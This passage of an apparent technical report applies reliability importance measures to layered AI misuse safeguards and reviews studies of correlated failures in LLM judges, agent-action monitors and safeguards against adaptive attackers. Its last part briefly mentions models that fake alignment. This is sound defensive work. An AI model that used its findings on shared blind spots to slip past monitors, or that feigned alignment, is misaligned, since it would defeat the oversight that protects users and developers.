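RRW and Fussell-Vesely importance each give all six pairs the same value. Perfecting any pair would remove all the risk, and every successful misuse completes a cut set that contains at least one member of each pair.

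RAW does distinguish them, but it ranks monitoring and response last. Enforcement already fails 99% of the time, so losing it completely would raise the risk only from 0.0198 to 0.02. Borgonovo notes that a group of events under the same OR gate has the same RAW as each event alone.

The developer can therefore use a group's RAW to identify which safeguards it must protect. If an attacker found a way round both the refusal and the filter, 99% of attempts would succeed, so those two need the closest watch. RAW can't be used to decide what to improve, because it measures how much worse a safeguard could get. A safeguard that hardly works can't get much worse, though it may have a lot of room to improve. Once the developer has improved monitoring and response, the group RAW for those two rises from 1.01 to 5.3, and enforcement becomes worth protecting too.

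*Importance measures in risk-informed decision making* (2011) also recommends different measures for different uses. It recommends RAW, under the name "risk increase factor", when components have already failed or engineers plan to take them out of service. For ranking and optimisation, it recommends criticality importance and sums of criticalities. Like the DIM, these sums leave out interactions. They are 2.00 for the refusal and the filter and 0.18 for monitoring and response, so they would also lead this developer to the wrong pair.

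Birnbaum importance has no accepted group version, because the derivative of Q and the difference Q(q = 1) − Q(q = 0) agree for one event but not for two. For monitoring and response, an analyst could choose among at least three extensions:

- The sum of the two derivatives is 0.004.
- The mixed derivative is −0.02, but this is the joint importance, which leaves out the individual effects.
- The risk when both events are certain, minus the risk when both are impossible, is 0.02.

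Borgonovo calculates the third quantity in an appendix and accepts it as a correct probability, but he recommends the DIM for joint changes instead. The choice hardly matters for the developer's purpose, because none of these quantities depends on how much the proposals would reduce the failure probabilities.

### Total-order importance for groups

Total-order importance depends on the proposals, and it extends easily to groups. Borgonovo and Smith define a group's total effect as the sum of all the terms in the expansion of the change in risk that involve at least one member, counting each term once. The group's total-order importance is its total effect divided by the whole change in risk. The shortcut for single events also works for groups, but the analyst restores the whole group at once.

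Restoring both monitoring and response raises the risk from 0.001862 to 0.009702. This increase of 0.00784 is 43.7% of the total change of 0.017938.

| Group | Sum of the members' total-order importances | Total-order importance of the group |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.089 | 0.108 |
| D and R | 0.787 | 0.437 |
| Any mixed pair | 0.438 | 0.606 |

The members' values do not add up to the group's value, because the sum counts interactions between the members twice. Borgonovo and Smith give an example in which the difference is small. Their system has three components and fails when two of them fail. When each failure probability is raised by a tenth, the values of the second and third components sum to 0.826, while the group's value is 0.801. The difference of about 0.024 consists of the interactions that involve both components.

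In the running example, the mixed pairs are the worst ones to choose, even though one of them has the highest total-order importance. Total-order importance measures the benefit lost when a group is left out of the full set. Leaving out the refusal and monitoring would weaken one layer and disable enforcement, so little of the benefit would remain. A developer who can implement only two of the four safeguards should leave out the pair with the lowest total-order importance, which is the refusal and the filter, at 0.108. Monitoring and response alone provide the other 0.892 of the full benefit.

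Group values also simplify a large model. If the analyst treats the two layers in front of enforcement as one group and enforcement as another, the expansion has three terms instead of fifteen. Borgonovo and Smith use such grouping to study the 15 systems of a spacecraft. But the choice of groups affects the conclusions. If the analyst groups the proposals by stage, the two groups are substitutes, because their separate benefits add up to 145% of the whole change. If one team were responsible for the refusal and monitoring and another for the filter and response, grouping the same proposals by team would make the groups complements, because their separate benefits would add up to only 79%.

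### The Shapley value

The Shapley value is an average over all the orders in which the changes can be made. The next table shows its calculation for the running example. The four improvements have 24 possible orders, and each improvement takes each position in six of them.

| Position in the order | Average cut in risk from A, or from B | Average cut in risk from D, or from R |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.00594 | 0.00160 |
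| Second | 0.00503 | 0.00555 |
| Third | 0.00293 | 0.00698 |
| Fourth | 0.00080 | 0.00706 |
| All positions | 0.00367 | 0.00530 |

Dividing the last row by the whole change gives the shares already reported, which are 20.5% each for the refusal and the filter, and 29.5% each for monitoring and response. The shares sum to 100% because the four contributions in any one order sum to the whole change.

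In 1975 Barlow and Proschan proposed a closely related measure for reliability engineering, which ranks each component by the probability that its failure is the one that brings the system down. Marichal and Mathonet (2012), in *Computing system signatures through reliability functions*, explain that this index equals the Shapley value when the components' lifetimes are independent and follow the same continuous distribution. They also describe Owen's quick way to calculate it, which is to set all the failure probabilities to the same value x and integrate each component's Birnbaum importance from x = 0 to x = 1.

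In the running example, the Birnbaum importance of the refusal becomes 2x² − x³, which integrates to 5/12, or 41.7%. The filter has the same value. Monitoring and response each have a Birnbaum importance of x² − x³, which integrates to 1/12, or 8.3%.

These figures rank the four safeguards in the opposite order to the 20.5% and 29.5% above because the two sets of Shapley values divide different totals. Barlow and Proschan's index describes safeguards that all start out working and fail one by one in a random order. It depends only on the structure of the system, not on the present failure rates or the proposals. To interpret a safeguard's Shapley value, a reader needs to know which total the analyst divided.

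*Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) reviews importance measures alongside cooperative game theory, the source of the Shapley value. A more applied paper, *Importance measures for degrading components based on cooperative game theory*, uses the Shapley value to divide a decline in a system's reliability among the components whose wear caused it. This division makes sense because the decline involves all the components and the engineer wants to account for all of it.

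### What a share of credit tells a buyer

After a developer has made all four improvements, Shapley shares are a reasonable way to divide the credit among the teams, because they cover the whole benefit and do not depend on which team finished first. But a buyer has to choose before making the changes, and a share averages over situations that differ widely. Better monitoring contributes 80% of the whole change if it is added after only the faster response, and 4% if it is added after only the refusal and the filter. Its share of 29.5% does not predict its contribution in either case. *Feature Importance* (2023), a critique of Shapley values in statistics, similarly objects that it is unclear what a value of 7.2 means, or why importance should be additive at all.

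Adding up the shares for each pair gives 59.0% for monitoring and response, 50.0% for each mixed pair and 41.0% for the refusal and the filter. This correctly ranks monitoring and response first, but it wrongly puts the mixed pairs above the refusal and the filter, which cut the risk by 51.0%, compared with 35.7% for a mixed pair. A developer with money for one improvement who relied on the shares would wrongly choose monitoring or response.

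The shares also depend on the list of proposals. If the developer could not hire more responders and withdrew that proposal, monitoring's share would fall from 29.5% to 10.7%, even though the monitoring project had not changed. A buyer who kept using the old shares would pair monitoring with the refusal or the filter and lose much of the available benefit.

Statisticians face the same problem when they select variables for a predictive model. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) describes a chain in which the first variable influences the second, the second influences the third, and only the third influences the outcome directly. The first two add nothing to a prediction that already uses the third, yet their Shapley values are 2/6 and 5/6, against 11/6 for the third. Similarly, if either of two identical filters would stop all misuse, each would get half the credit, although a developer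 who had one would gain nothing by buying the other.

Zheng and Raskutti replace the average with the minimum, so a variable counts as redundant if it contributes nothing in at least one context. Their method requires that a variable that is useless in one context stays useless when the analyst adds more variables. Complementary safeguards violate this condition. If the response team never acted on flags, better monitoring alone would contribute nothing, so its minimum would be zero even though the best bundle might include it.

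Flores, Molina and Tejada (2014) propose an alternative in *The Shapley Group Value*, which is to calculate a Shapley value for each group. They point out that the k players with the highest individual values are not always the best group of k. Their method merges the group into a single player and averages its contribution over all the orders in which it and the remaining players could join. In the running example, this gives 65.1% for monitoring and response, 52.4% for each mixed pair, and 39.6% for the refusal and the filter.

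The mixed pairs still rank above the refusal and the filter, because the average includes cases where somebody also makes the other improvements. Flores and colleagues consider this an advantage. They argue that scoring a group by what it achieves alone makes the pessimistic assumption that nobody will make the other improvements. That argument applies to a team that must choose two improvements without knowing what other teams will do. But a developer who controls the whole budget knows that the other two improvements will not happen, and should use the direct scores.

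## Deciding whether interactions matter in a large model

When a model has hundreds of basic events, an analyst can't score every combination of them and first needs to know whether interactions are large enough to matter. If they are negligible, ranking the events by their individual effects is enough. Borgonovo and Smith proposed a test for this in 2011 and applied it to a model of a lunar mission. Interactions fade as changes get smaller, so an analyst can ignore them below a certain size of change, which Borgonovo and Smith call the interaction threshold.

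### Finding the threshold

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a series of changes to the failure probabilities, from very small ones up to the largest that the decision could involve.
2. At each size, calculate the individual effect and the total effect of every event.
3. Subtract the individual effect from the total effect to get the part due to interactions, and divide its size by the size of the total effect.
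4. Stop at the first size at which this ratio reaches a chosen limit for any event.

The limit is a matter of judgement. Borgonovo and Smith use 10% and advise analysts to adapt it to the application.

The next table applies the procedure to the running example, whose numbers are illustrative, by making the same fraction of all four proposed changes.

| Fraction of the proposed changes | Interaction ratio for D, and for R | Interaction ratio for A, and for B | Best pair to improve |
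|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.5% | A and B |
| 2% | 13% | 1% | A and B |
| 10% | 41% | 5% | A and B |
| 20% | 56% | 13% | A and B |
| 50% | 72% | 55% | A and B |
| 100% | 77% | 644% | D and R |

Monitoring and response reach the 10% limit at about 1.5% of the proposed size, when each failure probability has fallen only from 0.9 to 0.888. The refusal and the filter reach it at about 16%. The proposed changes are much larger than either of these sizes, so the developer should not rely on individual effects.

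Above the threshold, the individual effects are inaccurate, but they still lead to the right choice of pair until the changes reach about 60% of the proposed size, some forty times the threshold. Up to that point, the refusal and the filter remain the best pair. An analyst can safely skip the more careful calculation below the threshold, but above it has to recalculate the bundles to find out whether the decision changes.

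Borgonovo and Smith describe the ratio as the percentage of an event's importance that comes from interactions. That description fits monitoring but not the refusal at full size. The refusal's ratio is 644% because its interactions have the opposite sign to its individual effect and are more than six times as large as what remains after the two partly cancel.

Testing changes of several sizes can also reveal interactions that a single comparison would not show. For the three voting filters that miss everything, perfect replacements gave individual and total effects of zero. If the developer halves each filter's miss rate, the individual effects are still zero but each total effect is 0.25, so the ratio is 100%.

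### Why large cut sets lower the threshold

A short calculation explains much of what the two large studies found. Suppose an event belongs to a minimal cut set with m members and probability P, and the analyst multiplies every member's probability by a factor f. Changing only this event's probability adds (f − 1)P to the risk. Changing it last, after those of the other m − 1 members, adds fᵐ⁻¹(f − 1)P. If the overlaps between cut sets are small, the total effect is fᵐ⁻¹ times the individual effect. If the frequency of an initiating event also changes, it counts as one more member.

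An event in a two-member cut set crosses a 10% limit when all the probabilities rise by 11%. The rise needed is 5.4% in a three-member cut set and 1.8% in a seven-member cut set. If the probabilities rise a hundredfold, the event's total effect is 100 times its individual effect with two members, 10,000 times with three and a million times with four.

### A reactor accident with 44 basic events

Borgonovo studied a hundredfold rise of this kind in *A Methodology for Determining Interactions in Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models*. The model represents a loss-of-coolant accident at the Advanced Test Reactor and has one initiating event, 44 basic events and 239 minimal cut sets. Each input has a probability distribution for the analysts' uncertainty about its value. Borgonovo moved every input from the 5th to the 95th percentile of its distribution and calculated all the individual and total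 effects with 92 model evaluations.

The preprint gives the core damage frequency as 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ per year at the low values and 2.0 × 10⁻¹² at the high ones. These figures must be swapped, because every effect in the preprint is positive, so the frequency has to rise. The initiating event's effect confirms this, since raising the event's frequency a hundredfold adds 99 times the starting risk, and its listed individual effect of 1.98 × 10⁻¹⁰ is 99 times 2.0 × 10⁻¹². The core damage frequency therefore rises about 40,000-fold, and the individual effects add up to only about 0.5% of that rise.

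The initiating event ranks first by both individual and total effect. Below it, the order changes greatly:

| Basic event | Rank by individual effect | Rank by total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 22, level control faults | 2 | 9 |
| 11, valve paths fail to open from a common cause | 3 | 12 |
| 12, both injection paths lost from a common cause | 4 | 17 |
| 30, pump 4 out for testing or maintenance | 13 | 2 |
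| 29, heating and ventilation fail for pump 3 | 26 | 3 |
| 17, pump 1 out for testing or maintenance | 27 | 4 |

The two rankings hardly agree. Borgonovo reports a Savage score correlation of −0.03 between them, and recalculating it from the ranks printed for the 44 basic events gives about 0.14.

The reason is the size of the cut sets. The total effect of event 22 is 100 times its individual effect, so its only partner is the initiating event. Once coolant is lost, a level control fault is enough to damage the core. Ten other basic events follow the same pattern. A pump failure does harm only in combination with other failures, in most cases failures of the two other pumps. The effects and probabilities listed in the paper are enough to work out how much of the risk comes from each type of cut set:

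| Basic events in the cut set | Share of risk at the 5th percentiles | At the listed probabilities | At the 95th percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.5% | 76% | 25% |
| Two | 0.5% | 11% | 13% |
| Three | 0.02% | 13% | 62% |

An operator choosing one repair would therefore use the ranking by individual effects in a plant where single failures cause almost all the damage, and the ranking by total effects in a plant where three pumps often fail together.

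At the listed probabilities, the actual plant is between these extremes. Event 22 accounts for about 20% of the risk and event 30 for about 11%, so these two still rank in the order given by their individual effects. But event 30 would overtake event 22 if all the basic events were about one and a half times as likely as listed. That is well within the stated uncertainty, since each 95th percentile is ten times the median. The reversal is therefore realistic, although the near-zero correlation comes from comparing two extreme cases.

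The finding that interactions dominate for every event depends more on the study's design. Interactions make up 99% of event 22's total effect only because the frequency of the initiating event also rose a hundredfold. If Borgonovo had kept that frequency fixed, event 22 and the ten events like it would have shown no interactions. The ranking of the 44 basic events would have stayed the same, because the frequency multiplies every cut set equally.

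Whether an effect counts as an interaction also depends on how the analyst defines the inputs. Borgonovo repeated the study with 31 parameters, some of which several basic events share. For example, one parameter is the probability that heating and ventilation fail for a pump, and it applies to all three pumps. Its individual effect is about 110 times the sum of the three separate events' individual effects, because raising it makes all three pumps less reliable at once. The parameter's individual effect therefore includes the interactions among those events. The parameter ranks 5th by individual effect, while the three events rank 17th, 26th and 30th. Even so, the two parameter rankings had a correlation of only 0.06.

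### A lunar mission with 393 basic events

Borgonovo and Smith's model, developed for NASA, covers eight phases of a lunar mission, from launch to landing back on Earth. It contains 150 fault trees and about 800 basic events. The software discarded cut sets with probabilities below 10⁻¹⁵, which left 4,446 minimal cut sets and 393 basic events. The analysts again based the size of each change on the uncertainty about that input and raised all the inputs together.

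Calculating the individual and total effects of all 393 events took 788 evaluations of the model and a few seconds on a personal computer. For 342 events, interactions made up at least 10% of the total effect. That count weights trivial and important events equally, but interactions also made up most of the total effect for seven of the ten most important events.

Event 152 had the largest total effect, about 35% of the rise in risk, although its individual effect was only 0.3%. Event 143 was similar, with a total effect of 33% and an individual effect of 0.6%. Event 374 had the largest individual effect, 16.8%, and no noticeable interactions. A manager who ranked events by individual effect would concentrate on event 374 and could prevent at most about 17% of the rise. Keeping event 152 at its old probability would prevent twice as much. Borgonovo and Smith withhold the events' names for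 confidentiality, so outsiders cannot judge whether controlling event 152 would be practical.

They also grouped the events into 15 systems. With so few groups, they could evaluate all 32,768 combinations, which took about an hour. The interaction between systems 2 and 3 contributed more to the rise than any individual system or any other interaction. They found no significant interactions among three or more systems.

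| System | Total-order importance | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | Interaction with system 3 |
| 3 | 35% | Interaction with system 2 |
| 12 | 17% | Its individual effect |

Borgonovo and Smith note that protecting either system 2 or system 3 is enough to remove their interaction, but they do not work out which system should come next. Once system 2 is safe, most of the benefit of protecting system 3 is gone, so a manager who could protect two systems should probably choose system 12 second, even though system 3 ranks higher.

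To find the threshold, they varied the error factor, the ratio of an input's 95th percentile to its median, across 14 values from 1.001 to 12. Interactions first passed the 10% limit at an error factor of 1.01, where an input's 95th percentile is only 2% above its 5th. Interactions dominated the results above an error factor of 1.7, where the 95th percentile is nearly three times the 5th.

According to the cut-set formula, a 2% rise can pass the 10% limit only for events in cut sets with at least seven members. The procedure stops as soon as any event passes the limit, however little that event adds to the risk, so a few events in unusually large cut sets may have determined the threshold for the whole model. An analyst can prevent minor events from doing this by applying the limit only to events with a substantial total effect.

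Borgonovo and Smith also express the threshold as an average change of 0.004 in a basic event's probability, and suggest that interactions can be ignored for smaller changes. This figure is doubtful because their formula for converting the error factor (EF) into a change gives the distance between the two percentiles as 2 × EF × median. The correct distance is (EF − 1/EF) × median, which is about 100 times smaller at an EF of 1.01. If they used the formula as printed, the average change at the threshold was about 0.00004.

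Even a correct average would be a poor guide for other models, because a rise of 0.004 would triple a probability of 0.002 but hardly affect one of 0.9. Developers of AI systems should calculate the threshold for their own model.

### Uncertainty ranges and planned changes

Both studies moved every input in the same direction and over most of its uncertainty range, which favours interactions because such changes multiply quickly in the cut-set formula. If the reactor's 45 inputs were independent, the probability that all of them exceeded their 95th percentiles at once would be about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁹. Poor maintenance throughout the plant could raise many failure probabilities together, but the reactor study does not model such a cause.

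Interactions are often smaller when inputs vary independently. *A new moment-independent uncertainty importance measure based on cumulative residual entropy* (2024) analyses a risk model with two initiating events and five basic events, all varying at random. It attributes about 31% of the uncertainty in the result to higher-order contributions. That is far below the 99.5% that interactions contributed in the reactor study, though the comparison is loose because the models differ and this measure divides uncertainty instead of a single change in risk.

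Analysts therefore need a reason for the size of the changes they choose. An NRC advisory committee reviewed a sensitivity study that multiplied failure rates by five and judged the justification for that factor to be weak. The factor strongly affects how large interactions appear. Multiplying by five makes the total effect 5 times the individual effect in a two-member cut set and 25 times in a three-member one. With a factor of 1.1, those ratios are only 1.1 and 1.21.

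The importance of interactions also depends on the direction of the changes. Borgonovo and Smith illustrate this with a small belief network, a model that calculates the probability of an observation from the probabilities of related events. When they raised its four inputs by 0.1 each, the individual effects added up to 125% of the actual change because interactions opposed them. When they lowered the inputs by 0.1 each, the individual effects added up to only 90% because interactions reinforced them. A threshold calculated for increases in failure probabilities may therefore be wrong for decreases.

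For a decision about safeguards, the natural choice is a series of steps towards the changes the developer is considering. The developer can examine uncertainty about the present failure rates separately, by repeating the calculation from several plausible starting points. *Interactions and computer experiments*, a later study, similarly finds that no single method correctly identifies the causes of interactions in computer models, and recommends combining indicators for specific changes with indicators that cover the whole range of the inputs.

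Neither large study checked its rankings against real failures. Smith and Borgonovo call the lunar mission "hypothetical" in *Determining Interactions in PSA models*, the conference version of their study. Even at the higher frequency in the reactor model, this accident would damage the core only about once in 12 million years, so no operating record could show which events matter most.

Other analyses of the same reactor model have also produced different rankings. When Antoniano-Villalobos and colleagues assumed independent inputs, the distribution parameters of events 21, 28 and 34 mattered most. These events are spurious openings of the pumps' circuit breakers, and none ranks higher than 38th in Borgonovo's study by either individual or total effect. The two analyses address different questions, so their disagreement does not show that either ranking is wrong.

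## Allowing for safeguards that fail together

The risk function in the running example treats the four failures as independent, which is often doubtful for AI safeguards. A developer may build the filter from the same model that it trains to refuse, and a disguised request that gets past the filter will then probably get past the refusal training too. According to Borgonovo, the theory of importance measures developed in the 1970s and early 1980s also dealt with components that fail independently.

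### Interaction and dependence

People use the word "interaction" for two things. One is a property of the risk function, and it is what joint importance measures. The refusal and the filter interact strongly in this sense even if their failures are independent. The other is dependence, which is a property of the probabilities. Two safeguards are dependent if one is more or less likely to fail on attempts where the other has failed.

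Safeguards can be dependent without interacting. In the earlier example of a website and a programming interface with separate filters, the two filters may have the same blind spot. But each attempt meets only one filter, so the shared blind spot affects Q only through each filter's own miss rate.

Dependence changes the risk only where there is also interaction. The joint importance J₁₂ is the coefficient of the product q₁q₂ in the risk function. If the two failures are dependent, the product q₁q₂ has to give way to the true probability that both occur. The difference between the two is the covariance of the failures. As long as the pair is independent of everything else in the model,

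Q = Q calculated as if independent + J₁₂ × covariance

A tendency to fail together increases the risk for layers that must all fail, where J₁₂ is positive, and reduces it for links that must all work, where J₁₂ is negative. If monitoring and response always failed on the same attempts, enforcement would fail 90% of the time instead of 99%, because a second failure on the same attempt does no further damage.

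### A weakness shared by the refusal and the filter

Analysts usually include a shared cause in a fault tree by adding it as a separate basic event. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) describes software that does this for aircraft and similar systems. The analyst defines a common cause, such as debris from an engine burst, and lists the faults it triggers, either all at once or in a cascade. The software treats all other faults as independent.

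Suppose that some attempts use a disguise that neither the refusal nor the filter recognises. Call this event W and give it the probability w = 0.05, which is illustrative like the other numbers. When W occurs, both safeguards fail. Otherwise they fail independently, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1 as before. The probability that both fail is

w + (1 − w)ab = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069

instead of 0.02. Multiplying by 0.99 for enforcement gives Q = 0.0683, so about one attempt in fifteen succeeds instead of one in fifty.

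Some of this increase occurs because the disguise makes each safeguard worse on its own. The refusal now fails on 24% of all attempts and the filter on 14.5%. A developer who measured these two rates and multiplied them would expect both to fail on 3.5% of attempts, about half the true figure. If the original 20% and 10% came from tests that already included disguised requests, the safeguards must fail less often than that on undisguised ones, and both would fail on 5.8% of all attempts.

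| Change | Cut in risk without the shared weakness | Cut in risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| Better refusal (A) | 30% | 8.3% |
| Better monitoring (D) | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| A and B (refusal, filter) | 51.0% | 14.0% |
| A or B, with D or R | 35.7% | 15.7% |
| D and R (monitoring, response) | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Halving the shared weakness | – | 35.5% |

The refusal and the filter have dropped from the second-best pair to the worst. Improving both still removes almost as much risk as before (0.0096 instead of 0.0101), but the total risk is now more than three times as large, and the improvements don't reduce the part that comes from the disguise. Even if the developer eliminated every other failure of the refusal and the filter, the risk would fall by only 27.5%. Enforcement catches disguised attempts as readily as ordinary ones, so the figure for monitoring and response stays at 80.8%.

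That last figure assumes that the disguise does not also fool the monitoring. If it does, the present risk rises only from 0.0683 to 0.0688, because monitoring already fails nine times in ten. But in that case improving monitoring and response would cut the risk by only 22.1%, while halving the shared weakness would cut it by 35.6%. The developer's best choice therefore depends on whether the disguise also fools the monitoring, which is hard to tell from the present rate of harm.

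### Effects on the importance measures

With the shared weakness W in the tree, the remaining events are independent again, and all the earlier formulas apply. W has a criticality importance of 0.71. Criticality importance drops from 1.00 to 0.28 for the refusal and the filter, and stays at 0.09 for monitoring and response. W and the refusal have a joint importance of −0.099, which makes them complements, so removing W would make a better refusal worth 30% again.

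An analyst who does not know the cause has to work with the dependent events directly, which makes the measures ambiguous. Birnbaum importance can be calculated in several ways that agree when failures are independent, but Miziuła and Navarro point out in *Birnbaum importance measure for reliability systems with dependent components* that they can disagree when failures are dependent. The next table compares three versions of the refusal's Birnbaum importance and the cut in risk that each would predict for the proposed improvement, which lowers the refusal's overall failure rate from 24% to 18.3%.

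| What the analyst calculates | Value | Predicted cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate when the refusal has failed, minus the rate when it has worked | 0.285 | 24% |
| Harm rate if the refusal always fails, minus the rate if it always works | 0.144 | 12% |
| Change in Q per unit change in the refusal's failure rate, with w fixed | 0.099 | 8.3% |

Only the derivative predicts the true effect. The first version is the easiest to estimate from records of past attempts, but it is nearly three times too high. This is because the attempts that get past the refusal include the disguised ones, which also get past the filter. A test with the refusal switched on and off would measure the second version.

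Miziuła and Navarro also choose the derivative. They describe dependence with a copula, a function that turns the components' separate probabilities into joint ones, and keep it fixed while one component improves. Keeping w fixed is a different assumption and can give a different value. The analyst has to decide which aspect of the dependence will stay the same when a component improves, because this cannot be determined mathematically.

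Strong dependence can even reverse a ranking. In one of their examples, a network has two routes, one through components 1 and 2 and the other through 3 and 4, and component 5 is a bridge that also allows the routes 1–5–4 and 3–5–2. If each component works half the time, independently of the others, the Birnbaum importance is 0.375 for each outer component and 0.125 for the bridge. If components 1 and 4 instead almost always work or fail together, and so do 2 and 3, the network needs both pairs to work without the bridge but only one pair with it. The importance of the bridge then rises to about 0.5, and that of each outer component falls to about 0.25. In a three-component system from the same paper, weak dependence had little effect as long as the components were equally reliable.

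Joint importance is less of a problem. *Joint reliability-importance of components* (Armstrong, 1995) removed Hong and Lie's assumption of independence. The values become harder to calculate because covariances can enter the formula, but the sign keeps its meaning. In the example, the joint importance of monitoring and response is minus the probability that the refusal and the filter both fail. Its value was −0.02 and is now −(0.0348 + 0.0342) = −0.069, where 0.0342 is the covariance. Monitoring and response are still complements, and more strongly so, because more attempts reach enforcement.

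Conditional probabilities can also represent dependence, but they can differ between cut sets. In {A, B, D}, the correct probability for the filter is 0.2875, its miss rate on attempts that have already got past the refusal. Suppose the developer also gives some researchers a version of the model without refusal training. On that route, the filter's failure belongs to a cut set without A, where the correct probability is 0.145. The filter's failure is a single basic event but now has two probabilities, so Q has no single derivative with respect to the filter's failure probability. The proposed better filter would reduce the 0.145 by 20% but the 0.2875 by only 8%.

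Splitting the calculation into cases avoids this. *Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025) does so for fault trees that share components. It fixes the state of each shared component, which makes the trees independent, so their probabilities can be multiplied. In the example, the risk is 0.99 when the disguise is present and 0.0198 when it is absent. Weighting each risk by the probability of its case gives 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.0198, which is again 0.0683.

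### Evidence that AI models make the same mistakes

Several recent studies may help in choosing how large w should be. They measured how often different language models go wrong together, mostly on tasks other than stopping misuse.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did accurate models that shared neither. These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often both are wrong, which is what a risk function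 needs.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, come closer to that quantity. They had language models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing models from different developers did not help much, since errors were about as correlated between different developers' top models (0.42) as among three Gemini models from Google (0.40). The correlation between a top model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07.

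In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another. Each was wrong on roughly a third of 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli converts the average correlation ρ into an effective number of independent judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is 2.2 for nine judges with ρ = 0.39. Adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it, and many of the items were ambiguous, so on some of the 51 the models may have read a sentence differently from most people.

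An effective number of judges measures how precise an average is. It should not be used as the number of layers in a risk function, because a stack of safeguards fails only when every layer misses.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports the highest correlation between models' errors, 0.77, and compares it with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave probabilities for 568 events whose outcomes were known. But part of the 0.77 comes from the events. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so two forecasters with nothing else in common will both be far off when something surprising happens.

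When a developer uses one model to check another, the similarity between the two matters most. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

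### Tests of stacked safeguards

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured joint failures in real safeguards that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent takes them. One safeguard is a set of 174 fixed text-matching rules, and the others are language models acting as judges. The test included 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked.

| Pair | Miss rate of each | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
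|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

These counts allow a rough estimate of w. If two safeguards fail together only through a shared weakness, then

w = 1 − P(first works) × P(second works) / P(both work)

For the two judges this gives 0.048, close to the 0.05 assumed in the example. That assumption is therefore not extreme, although the estimate comes from only one pair of judges from one developer, and a single all-or-nothing weakness is a crude model of how they fail.

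Yang also expresses each stack as the number of independent layers with the same typical miss rate that would produce the observed joint miss rate. Two judges count as 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules plus a judge count as about two. On the same scale, the refusal and the filter in the example count as 1.6. A judge from another developer, tested on two of the three sets of actions, was hardly more independent than one from the same developer. Yang does not claim that the rules and the judges are independent, because there were too few data to rule out a moderate association.

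Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule set's miss rate by a fifth, but stopped none of the actions that any combination of three judges had let through, because the judges were already catching what the new rules caught. This matters to developers who use importance measures, because the effect of an improvement depends on which failures it removes, and a single failure probability does not contain that information.

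The results also depended on what counted as a failure. One judge often sent actions to a human instead of blocking them, and its miss rate was 1.4% if these referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they did not. Five of Yang's conclusions changed with that choice. As with monitoring and response, a referral helps only if a person acts on it.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied seven safeguards against an attacker who adapts to each one. Excluding the strongest safeguard, the correlation between any two was 0.49 to 0.65. Much of this correlation came from differences between the requests rather than a weakness shared by the safeguards, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others whichever safeguard is used. Even with no safeguards, two separate runs of the same attack had a correlation of 0.62. Adjusting for how easily each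 request gets answered removed 71% of the average correlation between safeguards.

Other studies disagree about how much of the dependence comes from hard cases. Yang's estimates range from 32% to 62%, depending on the measure of difficulty. On the main dataset, Kohli attributes only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy to hard cases, but measures difficulty by how much people disagreed, and items that are easy for people may be hard for every model. Whether the dependence comes from hard cases does not affect Q, which depends only on how often the safeguards fail together, but it does affect the remedy. The developer can halve the weakness only if there is a specific flaw to repair. If the attempts are hard to recognise, the developer may need a safeguard that works differently.

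### How much diversity is worth

The shared-weakness model can estimate the benefit of that alternative. Suppose the developer replaces the filter, which misses 14.5% of harmful outputs overall, with one that misses 20% but is independent of the refusal. The refusal and the filter then both fail on 0.24 × 0.2 = 4.8% of attempts instead of 6.9%, so the replacement cuts the risk by 30% even though it misses more overall. An independent filter would reduce the risk as long as its miss rate was below 28.75%. The same reasoning applies to adding a third layer. A new filter that catches half of what reaches it, disguised or not, would halve the risk, while one that catches 90% of ordinary attempts but no disguised ones would cut it by only 25%.

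Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same argument about the techniques developers use to make the models themselves safe. Ten independent techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 would all fail one time in ten billion. If their failures were perfectly correlated, they would all fail one time in ten. If a shared cause had even a 0.001 probability of disabling all ten, joint failure would be ten million times as likely as under independence.

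They then check seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that pretends to share its developer's goals. Training on human ratings is vulnerable to five of the seven. Training on AI ratings and training a strong model on a weaker model's labels are each vulnerable to those five and one more. The most complementary affordable pair is debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal activations. The only condition that might defeat both is that the model generalises dangerously from its safety training.

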